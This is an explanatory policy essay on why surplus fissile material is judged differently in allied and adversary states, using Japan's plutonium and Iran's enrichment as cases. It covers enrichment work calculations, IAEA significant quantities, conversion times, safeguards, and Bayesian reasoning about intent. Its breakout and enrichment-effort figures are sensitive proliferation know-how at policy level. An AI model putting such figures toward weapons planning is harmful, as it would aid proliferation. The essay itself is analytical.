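# Why the same surplus nuclear capacity is read differently in allied and adversary states, and what follows for AI computing power

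## What is surplus nuclear capacity, and what can it show?

Surplus nuclear capacity is nuclear material, or capacity to produce it, beyond what a state's declared civilian programme needs. Several states without nuclear weapons hold some. A weapons programme could in principle use either Japan's surplus or Iran's, but other governments have reacted to the two very differently. Japan extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel under a long-term permission negotiated with the United States, and holds tonnes of it that no reactor has yet burned. Iran enriched uranium well past the level that power reactors use, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025 (International Atomic Energy Agency [IAEA], 2026). The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, decided before the end of that month to withdraw its inspectors from Iran.

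### Two routes to fissile material

Reactors and bombs both use fissile material, whose atomic nuclei split when slow neutrons hit them, releasing more neutrons. The most important fissile materials for both are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons need about 90 per cent. A modern plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them into cascades. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium. To reach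 90 per cent, operators can rearrange the pipework or feed the product through again.

Countries obtain plutonium by reprocessing spent reactor fuel. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until the fuel is dissolved and the plutonium chemically extracted. American scientists developed the process for the wartime bomb programme, and some of the plutonium went into the weapon that destroyed Nagasaki. Civilian interest came later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) attributes it to an unfounded worry that the world would run short of cheap uranium. A country can therefore end up with a reprocessing plant whose civilian purpose seemed reasonable when planning began but no longer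 applies.

The usual measure for both materials is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or above). The figures allow for losses in processing, so they are not critical masses. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the common description of a significant quantity as enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb.

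Some critics think the official values are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal, first made in a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, to cut both by a factor of about eight, to around 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. Everybody still uses the official values for comparisons, but a count of "bombs' worth" based on them may be too low.

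The form of the material matters as well as the amount. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each form into finished metal components for a weapon:

- plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal: 7 to 10 days
- the same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds: 1 to 3 weeks
- the same materials still inside irradiated fuel: 1 to 3 months
- uranium below 20 per cent: 3 to 12 months

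These estimates assume that the conversion plants already exist, technicians have tested the processes, and the rest of the bomb is already built. They are much too short for a country that has none of this. But the ranking still holds, and it is why a tonne of separated plutonium worries people more than a tonne of plutonium still in spent fuel.

### The reactor and the bomb compared

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, or SWU. The standard formula starts from a "value" for any mixture in which a fraction x of the uranium is uranium-235:

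V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The work a plant does is the value it has added:

SWU = P · V(product) + W · V(waste) − F · V(feed)

where P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, of depleted waste (the "tails") and of uranium fed in. The feed has to equal product plus waste, and the uranium-235 has to balance too, which fixes F and W once the three enrichment levels are chosen.

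Producing a kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent uranium-235 takes 9 kg of natural uranium and about 5.3 separative work units (SWU), assuming the natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235 and the tails retain 0.3 per cent. A large power reactor, of around 1,000 megawatts, takes on roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, which requires about 105,000 SWU.

A significant quantity, the benchmark amount of material for one nuclear weapon, is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing each kilogram of this enriched uranium takes 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 separative work units (SWU), so a significant quantity takes about 5,400 SWU.

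Enriching enough uranium for one weapon takes almost exactly as much effort as enriching one tonne of reactor fuel. A plant sized to fuel a single large reactor, with no surplus capacity, could instead produce enough uranium for about twenty weapons a year. Producing enough for the first would take under three weeks, not counting the time needed to reconfigure the cascades. A plant one-twentieth that size would be nearly useless for supplying fuel but could still produce enough for one weapon a year.

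Most of the effort also comes early, because that is when most of the uranium-238 has to be removed. The table shows the results of the same formula, with the same tails, for different starting materials.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one significant quantity at 90 per cent | SWU still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 5,360 | none |
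| 4 per cent (reactor fuel) | 670 kg | 1,810 | 66 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 126 kg | 510 | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 42 kg | 130 | 98 per cent |

A state in a hurry would probably leave more uranium-235 in the tails, using extra material to save enrichment work. That would change the exact figures but not the pattern. Making ordinary reactor fuel already takes two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to make weapons uranium. Low-enriched uranium has its own significant quantity, 75 kg of contained uranium-235. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center points out that 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent therefore counts as one significant quantity, but the same batch enriched to 90 per cent would contain nearly three.

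A plant can be dangerous even if its capacity only matches civilian demand or falls well below it. But capacity beyond that demand removes the ordinary explanation, which is civilian use. Twenty tonnes of reactor fuel for one reactor needs no further explanation, while material that no reactor needs does.

### What the treaty leaves open

The main legal text is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a device before 1967. Every other member promises in Article II not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept IAEA inspection of its civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, "without discrimination". No article limits how much uranium a state may enrich or how much plutonium it may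 keep.

The treaty also does not define "manufacture". In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Levite and Dalton (2026) argue that the negotiators knowingly left this gap because many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep a way back to it in an emergency. A member can withdraw on national security grounds with ninety days' notice and keep any material it has lawfully built up by then. The treaty does not ban enriching uranium beyond 20 per cent or casting plutonium into metal, although both have few peaceful uses today.

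The bargain rested on the expectations that weapons-grade material would be hard to make and harder to hide, and that states without weapons would mostly refrain from stockpiling it under a civilian pretext. Those expectations were reasonable in 1968, but they were never obligations. Levite and Dalton think a state has arguably gone too far once it has produced the fissile cores and other components of a weapon, even if it hasn't assembled them. Anything short of that is in what they call a gray area. So a government that objects to a neighbour's surplus usually can't show that the surplus itself breaks a rule, and has to argue from what it thinks the neighbour intends.

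### What inspectors can vouch for

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspection of a state's declared nuclear material. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The work is mostly bookkeeping, with plant operators recording what comes in and goes out and taking stock at intervals. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements and check whether measurement error could explain any shortfall. Seals and cameras monitor the material between inspections. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept almost 1,400 cameras running.

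IAEA inspectors traditionally aim to be able to conclude, at each plant, that nobody has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material. A surplus doesn't prevent this. If a government declares ten tonnes of plutonium and the inspectors find ten tonnes, they can conclude that none is missing. Levite and Dalton worry about this case, in which a state moves towards a weapons option while letting the agency certify each kilogram. The agency's analysts also map the technical routes by which a state could get weapons material, but the IAEA defines this exercise to exclude any judgement about whether the state intends to follow one. A state can even lawfully take material out of safeguards for a time for a military use that the treaty permits, such as submarine propulsion.

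In the 1990s, the agency began to look beyond declared sites for hidden ones, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states that had comprehensive agreements. This led to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it gives inspectors wider access and provides information on such things as uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and trade in specialised equipment. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the agency's board in June, calls these protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material.

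When a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can eventually draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To do so, it must have found no sign of diversion, of misuse of declared plants, or of undeclared material anywhere in the country. The agency can then inspect some facilities less intensively.

Most states lack the IAEA's broader conclusion that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, 137 of which also had an Additional Protocol in force, and drew the broader conclusion for 75. For another 61 states with a protocol, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material might exist and could vouch only for what they had declared. It could also vouch only for declared material in 31 states with no protocol. By mid-2025,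 the number of states with both agreements had risen to 138 (IAEA, 2025), and the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states that year.

The broader conclusion depends on how much the agency has been able to check as well as what it found, so a state can lack it without being accused of anything. Ukraine went without it again in 2025 because, as the European Union noted, conditions beyond the country's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The inspectors found no indication of a proliferation concern there.

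An Additional Protocol reduces doubt about secret plants, but it does much less to reduce doubt about a declared stockpile, where the question is what the state will do with material it is known to have. A clean finding for one year doesn't bind a government that takes office the next, and that government will still have the plutonium.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Specialists have used three terms loosely for states with surplus nuclear capacity, and Levite and Dalton try to define them more precisely. *Latency* is capacity that builds up as a by-product of a peaceful programme, or of other military work, with no plan for a weapons option. *Hedging* is capacity that a state acquires on purpose to keep the option open, while holding back from using it. The *threshold* is the most advanced form of hedging, where a state could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within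 roughly three to six months of deciding to.

Latency and hedging differ only in intention. Two countries could own identical plants and stocks, and one could be latent while the other was hedging. Levite and Dalton's definition of a threshold state also includes intention, since it requires a plan for turning the capability into weapons and some idea of how to gain politically from it. They judge that Japan could probably build nuclear weapons within months, but that there is little public evidence of active plans to do so. Japan would therefore need about as little time as a threshold state, but it doesn't meet their full definition unless evidence of such a plan emerges.

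An older, looser usage counted states as capable based on their industry and expertise, which produced some strange results. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) reviewed the data sets political scientists had relied on. Stephen Meyer had scored countries on indicators such as steel output, electrical capacity and nitric acid production, and had treated car and television factories as evidence of expertise in explosives and electronics. He found 34 states capable of building a bomb in 1982. Richard Stoll's update raised the number to 48 for 1992, partly by assuming that any country could buy uranium. A later version by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, although North Korea tested a weapon five years later.

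Sagan objected that none of these schemes treated enriched uranium or plutonium as a requirement. A similar mistake appeared in public debate. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons, and that the world was relying on their good intentions "if they have the required fissile material". Greenpeace dropped that condition and said that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within months.

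So it makes sense that analysts now watch the material. It is the hardest ingredient to get and the easiest to count. But Levite and Dalton list it as one of five things a threshold state needs. The others are:

- the ability to design and build a working warhead around the fissile core
- a missile or aircraft that can carry it
- armed forces that can guard, move and fire it
- a policy for holding the option in reserve and using it politically

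No international body has a standing mandate to inspect any of these four. "Breakout time", usually the time a state would need to produce one significant quantity, therefore covers only the one part in five that outsiders can measure. It could mislead in either direction. A country with plenty of uranium but no warhead design may be further from a weapon than outsiders would infer from its breakout time, while a country that has secretly finished everything else would need only the uranium.

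A surplus shows that a state could build a weapon sooner than it could without the surplus. How much sooner depends on the form of the material and the state of the other four ingredients. Having separated plutonium, or uranium enriched to 60 per cent, saves nearly all the work of producing the fissile material for a weapon. This matters for security whoever owns the stock, and a government that ignored it because it was on good terms with the owner would be making a factual mistake.

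A surplus does not show that a state has decided to build a weapon. The same number of kilograms can build up because reactors are delayed while the plants meant to supply them open on time, or because officials keep a programme alive to avoid the embarrassment of closing it. A state might also want the ability to build a weapon without ever intending to build one. Levite and Dalton suggest some further checks. The first is whether the scale and sequence of an activity fit its stated purpose, which a surplus fails almost by definition. The next two are whether separate activities together form a known route to a bomb, and whether the programme has the ordinary features of a civilian one, such as safety rules and liability arrangements. These two require evidence that an inventory of uranium or plutonium doesn't contain. American intelligence analysts faced this problem with Iran during the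 Biden administration. Once Iran had reached the nuclear threshold, their estimate of the danger came to depend mainly on what they believed its leaders wanted.

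## Why can two observers draw opposite conclusions from the same capacity?

Between the two world wars, Britain and France disagreed about how dangerous Germany was. The French saw a threat throughout, while the British thought conciliation might lead Germany to support the existing order. According to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), Britain and France each welcomed the other's rearmament after Hitler's rise. France felt less safe when Germany added weapons but safer when Britain did.

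Observers can reach opposite conclusions about the same nuclear surplus for three reasons. They may start with different beliefs about the state that owns it. They may disagree about how strongly the surplus is evidence of a weapons plan. Or they may agree on both but have very different amounts to lose. People arguing about a surplus rarely say which of these they are arguing about, so they often respond to points the other side didn't make.

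### Different priors

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a belief should change with new evidence. A prior is how likely an observer thought a weapons plan was before seeing the surplus. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the surplus is if there is a plan than if there is none. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

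odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose two analysts both think a state with a weapons plan is three times as likely to build up a surplus as a state without one. Before seeing any surplus, the first analyst, who trusts the state, puts the chance that it has a weapons plan at 1 per cent, while the second puts it at 30 per cent.

- First analyst: odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, and 3 / (3 + 99) is about 3 per cent.
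- Second analyst: odds of 30 to 70 become 90 to 70, and 90 / (90 + 70) is about 56 per cent.

One analyst still thinks a weapons plan very unlikely, and the other now thinks it more likely than not. They began 29 percentage points apart and finished 53 apart, although both gave the same evidence the same weight and neither made a mistake. A lot more evidence would eventually bring them together. After six independent findings, each with a ratio of 3, the first analyst would be at 88 per cent and the second above 99. But findings about a single programme are seldom independent, because a bigger plant and a bigger stockpile may both follow from one decision.

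History gives a rough base rate for setting figures like the 1 and the 30. Levite and Dalton count some thirty states that explored nuclear weapons, or at least a threshold capability, between the 1950s and the 1980s. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons, and most observers assume that Israel did too, which makes about one in six. That rate may be too high for a state with a surplus, because all thirty had already shown some interest in weapons and this state may never have done so. It may also be too low, because some of the states that stopped may have had a real plan until they dropped it. A reasonable person could get either 1 per cent or 30 per cent from this history, depending on which of the earlier states the new one seems to resemble.

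In practice, governments probably base much of their prior about another state on their relationship with it. Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. Wendt was replying to John Mearsheimer, who explains what states do mainly by the distribution of material power. Wendt argued instead that weapons acquire meaning only through what states already understand about each other, and that this understanding comes from how they have treated each other before.

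The comparison only partly applies to a surplus, because Britain already has its weapons and Americans need only judge whom it would use them against. With a surplus, they must also judge whether the state will build a weapon at all. Friendship is good evidence about whom a state would threaten, but poor evidence about whether it will build a weapon. Levite and Dalton think that several countries are now interested in reaching the nuclear threshold, especially American allies who fear that the United States will abandon them. An American official who thinks an ally is unlikely to build a bomb simply because it is an ally is confusing the two questions.

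### Different readings of the evidence

How much a surplus shows depends on how often states with no weapons plan would end up with one anyway. This is partly a matter of the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), call the relevant property distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. They look at four things:

- whether the military and civilian versions differ physically
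- whether developers reach them by different routes
- whether states deploy them differently
- how quickly one can become the other

One study scored 24 weapons technologies on how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, and it gave nuclear technology a low mark for the whole period since 1945. A state that is honest about its peaceful aims would own much the same centrifuges as one that is lying, so merely owning them says little about which kind of state it is, and the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1. But the score covers all nuclear technology at once, so it doesn't distinguish a plant making fuel enriched to 4 per cent from one enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is much harder to explain as civilian.

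A state's military and civilian technologies can become easier or harder to tell apart even if its intentions stay the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as well as missile sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and pads for both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s American analysts could tell the two apart, because the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections in the arms talks of that decade.

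The United States and the Soviet Union each saw possible military uses in the other's spacecraft. When the two sides discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. They feared that it could attack Soviet satellites, or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans, who knew what they wanted the shuttle for, refused. In 1982 the CIA concluded that the planned Soviet space station Mir would give the Soviet military cover for weapons research.

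When outsiders can learn so little from the equipment itself, they need inspections to learn the rest. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states tolerate intrusive nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has low "integration", meaning it does a few specialised jobs and is separate from most of the armed forces and the economy. An inspector at a reprocessing plant therefore learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

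Inspection changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented figures, that a third of states with a weapons plan would leave their surplus open to inspectors, compared with five-sixths of states without one. Openness then has a ratio of 0.4 (one-third divided by five-sixths), and secrecy has a ratio of 4 (two-thirds divided by one-sixth). Multiplying each by the surplus's own ratio of 3 gives 1.2 for an open surplus and 12 for a hidden one.

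| Prior | Surplus open to inspectors (ratio 1.2) | Surplus, inspection unknown (ratio 3) | Surplus kept from inspectors (ratio 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 12 per cent | 25 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 34 per cent | 56 per cent | 84 per cent |

On these figures, openness matters a lot to each observer. But the suspicious observer is more worried about an open surplus (34 per cent) than the trusting observer is about a hidden one (11 per cent).

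Secrecy is also stronger evidence of a weapons plan in some states than in others. Vaynman and Volpe, discussing drone factories, point out that an adversary can use what inspectors learn to choose targets. A state that expects an attack therefore has a reason to hide its plants whether or not it wants a bomb, while a state under American protection mostly doesn't. When a state with good reason to fear being bombed refuses inspectors, the refusal is still evidence of a weapons plan, but weaker evidence than the same refusal from a state with nothing to fear.

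Observers may also attend to different evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how British officials judged Nazi Germany's intentions, and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. Political leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions. Chamberlain and other British ministers gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, and Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his mind about Soviet aims. Intelligence services relied on counting weapons, which they did well. In April 1938 the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

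If the pattern holds for nuclear programmes, an intelligence service that measures a surplus in kilograms will be more alarmed by it than a president who has just had a good meeting with the leader of the state that owns it. Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies judging non-democratic adversaries, so the findings don't show how leaders or intelligence services judge an ally. They also don't show which of the two groups judged better.

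### Different stakes

Two governments could agree that there is a 20 per cent chance of a weapons plan and still be right to respond differently. In the simplest version, acting makes sense when

probability of a plan > cost of acting / loss prevented

If acting means a loss of 5 units but would prevent a loss of 100, a government should act when the probability of the larger loss is above 5 per cent. If the loss it would prevent is only 10, it should wait until the probability passes 50 per cent. In practice, sanctions or an attack may fail, or may cause what they were meant to prevent, but the threshold for action still falls as the possible loss grows.

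*Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) describes how an adversary's bomb and an ally's bomb affect a powerful state differently. An adversary's bomb reduces the state's relative power and makes the adversary harder to coerce or fight. An ally's bomb raises the risk that the ally will drag its protector into a war, and leaves the protector less freedom of action. A powerful state therefore has reason to object to both, though most governments would probably not object equally strongly.

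A surplus can greatly reduce other states' security even when its owner means no harm. Jervis calls this problem the "security dilemma": many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended. A nuclear stockpile that reassures its owner about future fuel supplies likewise shortens the time its neighbours would have to respond if the owner decided to build weapons.

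Some states can wait longer than others for a rival's intentions to become clear. After the Napoleonic Wars, Jervis writes, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it would still have time to stop an aggressor whose intentions had become clear. Austria had strong powers all around it and would already be in grave danger by then. So Austria reacted to disturbances that Britain ignored, even if it was no more suspicious than Britain.

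Stephen Walt developed a similar idea into a general theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states band together against the greatest threat, which need not be the greatest power. They judge threat by a state's overall strength, its nearness, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Two governments can therefore agree on every fact about a nuclear programme and still read its surplus differently because one borders the country and the other is an ocean away. Intentions are the hardest of the four factors to measure, and they tend to matter most in the nuclear cases.

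High stakes also make official statements unreliable evidence of what a government believes. A government that has decided to act on a 10 per cent chance may talk as though it were certain, because such a low probability is a weak case for sanctions. A government protecting an ally may deny concerns that it does have.

### When a prior becomes self-confirming

This Bayesian account could excuse prejudice if a strong prior can justify almost any conclusion. An observer who is sure of a state's bad intentions may take its secrecy as a sign of guilt and its openness as a trick.

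Jervis gives an example from the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, a country proved itself an aggressor by objecting to the treaty. Jervis traces the mistake to a failure of empathy. Officials who know their own intentions are peaceful assume everybody else knows it too, so they can't see an honest reason for alarm.

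Before observers find out whether a surplus is open to inspection, their estimate must equal the average of the two estimates they might reach afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the middle row of the table, 25 per cent is the weighted average of 12 and 57. So if secrecy would raise the estimate, openness must lower it, and an observer who becomes more suspicious either way isn't updating on the evidence.

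A milder version is consistent and harder to argue with. Suppose an observer thinks nearly every state would open its declared plants, including 90 per cent of those with a weapons plan and 99 per cent of those without. If the observer initially puts the chance of a weapons plan at 25 per cent, openness would lower that estimate only to 23 per cent, while secrecy would raise it to 77. The state being watched will find this infuriating, since years of cooperation barely lower suspicion and a single refusal raises it sharply. Levite and Dalton's worry about a state that approaches a weapons option under full inspection gives this reading some support. The argument then has to be about the 90 per cent estimate, which people can at least check against past cases.

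Real officials sometimes break the rule. Yarhi-Milo found that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, never revised his view that the Soviet Union was expansionist, even after Gorbachev took costly steps to reassure the West. Hawks can always say that an adversary's concessions are deceptive, or that it made them only for economic reasons. Doves can explain away aggression in the same way. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic, and still thought so after they invaded Afghanistan.

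American intelligence estimates of the Soviet Union had a less visible fault, which was circular reasoning. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. This made their original assumptions look like conclusions drawn from evidence. Analysts could easily make the same mistake about a nuclear programme if they assume that a secret plant exists because the state wants a bomb, then cite the plant as evidence that the state wants one.

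Acting on a prior can also change the state being observed. Wendt argues that security dilemmas are self-fulfilling because when one state arms, others feel threatened and arm too, and each comes to define its interests against the rest. If he is right, a government that treats another state's surplus as a weapons programme for long enough may lead that state to start one. The government will then believe its suspicion was correct from the start, but the later evidence alone can't show whether it was.

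### The record of false alarms

Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, concludes that past observers often saw weapons plans that weren't there. Few of the states widely believed to be seeking nuclear weapons ever acquired them. Levite argues that the estimates were "skewed or even outright biased" and ascribed weapons intent where there was little or none, largely because analysts didn't seriously consider other motives, even for activity that looked as if it could only be for weapons. Levite was a senior official at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission from 2002 to 2007, so he is unlikely to take proliferation lightly. If he is right, people today should be less confident in their own suspicions.

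One such motive is bargaining. Volpe argues that states often stop short of a bomb because the ability to make fissile material already helps them extract concessions. Italy played up the prospect of building nuclear weapons in the 1960s to get more military assistance from the United States, and Libya traded away its enrichment capacity in 2003 for relief from sanctions. Other states stop because they don't want to lose an ally's protection, or because an indecisive government keeps the programme going without deciding what it is for.

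Leaving out such motives inflates the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst thinks that 90 per cent of states with a weapons plan would build up a surplus, and 10 per cent of states without one. The ratio is 9, and a prior of 30 per cent that a state has a plan rises to 79 per cent. If the analyst then recognises that bargaining, prestige and delayed reactors would leave 30 per cent of states without a plan with a surplus too, the ratio drops to 3 and the estimate to 56 per cent, without any new evidence about the state.

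Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, judges the American record less harshly. In the foreword to Levite and Dalton's essay, he calls it reassuringly good in most cases and names Iraq as an intelligence failure. The two judgements can both be right. Suppose five out of 100 states have a weapons plan, and an intelligence service spots 90 per cent of the real plans but wrongly suspects 20 per cent of the other states. It would catch four or five real cases and raise 19 false alarms. About four in five of its suspicions would be wrong, even though it would miss at most one real plan.

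Levite's finding is a limited guide to any particular surplus. A state that never built a bomb may have wanted one until sanctions, an ally's threats or an attack stopped it, so the lack of a bomb doesn't prove a lack of intent. The finding also doesn't show that observers exaggerated more about enemies than about friends. Morell's list of past American worries includes Taiwan and South Korea as well as North Korea. On this evidence, observers should lower their likelihood ratios for all states, which wouldn't by itself narrow the gap between allies and rivals.

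Observers also should not lower their estimates of a threat without limit. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s were alert to the danger of provoking a country that only wanted security, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. So they mistakenly treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A rule designed only to prevent false alarms would have led them to the same mistake.

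### How to tell updating from bias

Two observers can reach different conclusions about the same surplus without being biased, so a test for bias should compare how much each changes their beliefs. Yarhi-Milo notes that in Bayesian models, observers who start with the same beliefs and the same uncertainty should move by the same amount on the same evidence. If they start with different beliefs, the evidence should still multiply their odds by the same factor. For example, one analyst might go from 1 to 3 per cent and another from 30 to 56 per cent, which roughly triples the odds for both. If the first stayed at 1 per cent while the second jumped to 90, the second's odds would have risen by a factor of 21 while the first's stayed the same. The analysts would then need to point to some difference in the circumstances, such as a fear of attack that explains the secrecy, or admit that they are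 treating the same fact differently because of which state it concerns.

It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would change an assessment of intent. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, recommends that any such assessment state what would disconfirm it. For a surplus, the evidence against hostile intent might be that the state gives inspectors wider access, halts production, or sets a schedule for using up the stock and keeps to it. A suspicious observer who can't name anything that would lower their estimate of hostile intent, or a trusting one who can't name anything that would raise it, is no longer treating it as an estimate.

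An analyst should count each fact only once. A history of hidden plants is a good reason for a high prior, but an analyst who has set the prior that way can't use the same history to argue that today's surplus is especially sinister. The stakes should not affect the probability estimate at all. A state that could not survive being wrong has reason to act on a small chance, but its vulnerability doesn't make the chance any larger.

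None of these checks will settle what the prior should have been. Two careful observers could pass all of them and still have estimates of 3 per cent and 56 per cent. They could then usefully argue about whether the state has kept earlier promises, whether it has hidden plants before, and why it started the programme.

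## Why does Washington accept Japan's plutonium while Beijing calls it a danger?

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, the same as a year earlier and far more than any other country without nuclear weapons. According to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, Japanese reactors burned none of the plutonium in 2025 and no plant extracted more. The only significant transfer was the return of about 1.3 tonnes from France as finished fuel for the Takahama power station.

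The United States gave Japan long-term permission to reprocess spent nuclear fuel in the 1980s and has never withdrawn it. The Chinese military's newspaper says Japan's plutonium stock is enough for about 5,500 warheads. Neither government disputes the tonnage, which Japan publishes.

### How 44 tonnes becomes 5,500 warheads

The Chinese figure of about 5,550 warheads comes from dividing 44,400 kg of plutonium by 8 kg per warhead, as the military news site Defence Security Asia explains. The 8 kg is the IAEA's significant quantity. The same calculation works for each place where Japan keeps plutonium.

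| Location | Separated plutonium, end of 2025 | Divided by 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9,911 kg | 1,239 |
| Britain | 21,693 kg | 2,712 |
| France | 12,788 kg | 1,598 |
| Total | 44,392 kg | 5,549 |

More than three-quarters of the plutonium is in Britain and France, because Japanese power companies sent spent fuel there for reprocessing. Japan couldn't make weapons from it unless those countries shipped it back, and they plan to return it only as reactor fuel. The plutonium held in Japan would still be enough for about 1,240 warheads by this calculation, roughly twice the number the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China had at the start of 2025.

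About 7 tonnes of the plutonium in Japan is powder or other material at reprocessing and fuel plants. Most of the other 2.9 tonnes is in finished fuel. The powder is largely mixed oxide (MOX), a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. A weapon-maker would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium and then turn it into metal, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three weeks.

Some critics of the IAEA prefer a figure of about 1 kg per weapon, which would make the domestic stock alone enough for nearly 10,000 weapons. The 5,500 figure just converts the tonnage into a number of weapons. It isn't an upper limit or an estimate of how many Japan could build.

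### Reactor-grade plutonium and the missing warhead

By the Cabinet Office's figures, about 66 per cent of the plutonium is fissile, meaning plutonium-239 or plutonium-241. Weapons-grade plutonium is usually at least 93 per cent plutonium-239. The proportions differ because power companies leave fuel in their reactors for years to get the most energy out of it, and plutonium-240 builds up during that time.

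Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons spontaneously. In a bomb, a stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives have finished squeezing the core, and the core then blows itself apart too early. Reactor-grade plutonium also produces more heat and radiation than weapons-grade plutonium, which makes a warhead harder to build and maintain.

Defenders of Japan's programme have often argued that its plutonium can't be used in weapons because it is reactor-grade. But the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that even a simple design using such plutonium would reliably yield a kiloton or more, and that a state with advanced designs could overcome the material's disadvantages almost entirely. In 1977 the United States announced that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Sceptics reply that it never published the plutonium's composition, and that the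 term "reactor-grade" then included plutonium much closer to weapons-grade than Japan's. They have a point about the test, but the department's conclusion doesn't depend on it. The IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to both grades.

The composition therefore makes a Japanese plutonium bomb harder to build and its yield harder to predict, but it doesn't make the stock harmless. It also affects how quickly Japan could build a bomb. Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium metallurgist and former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Sneider (*How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy*) that Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year, but would probably need up to two years for a plutonium one. (Sneider's article wrongly describes the stock as weapons-grade.) If Hecker is right, Japan could build a first bomb faster with uranium than with the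 plutonium that Beijing counts.

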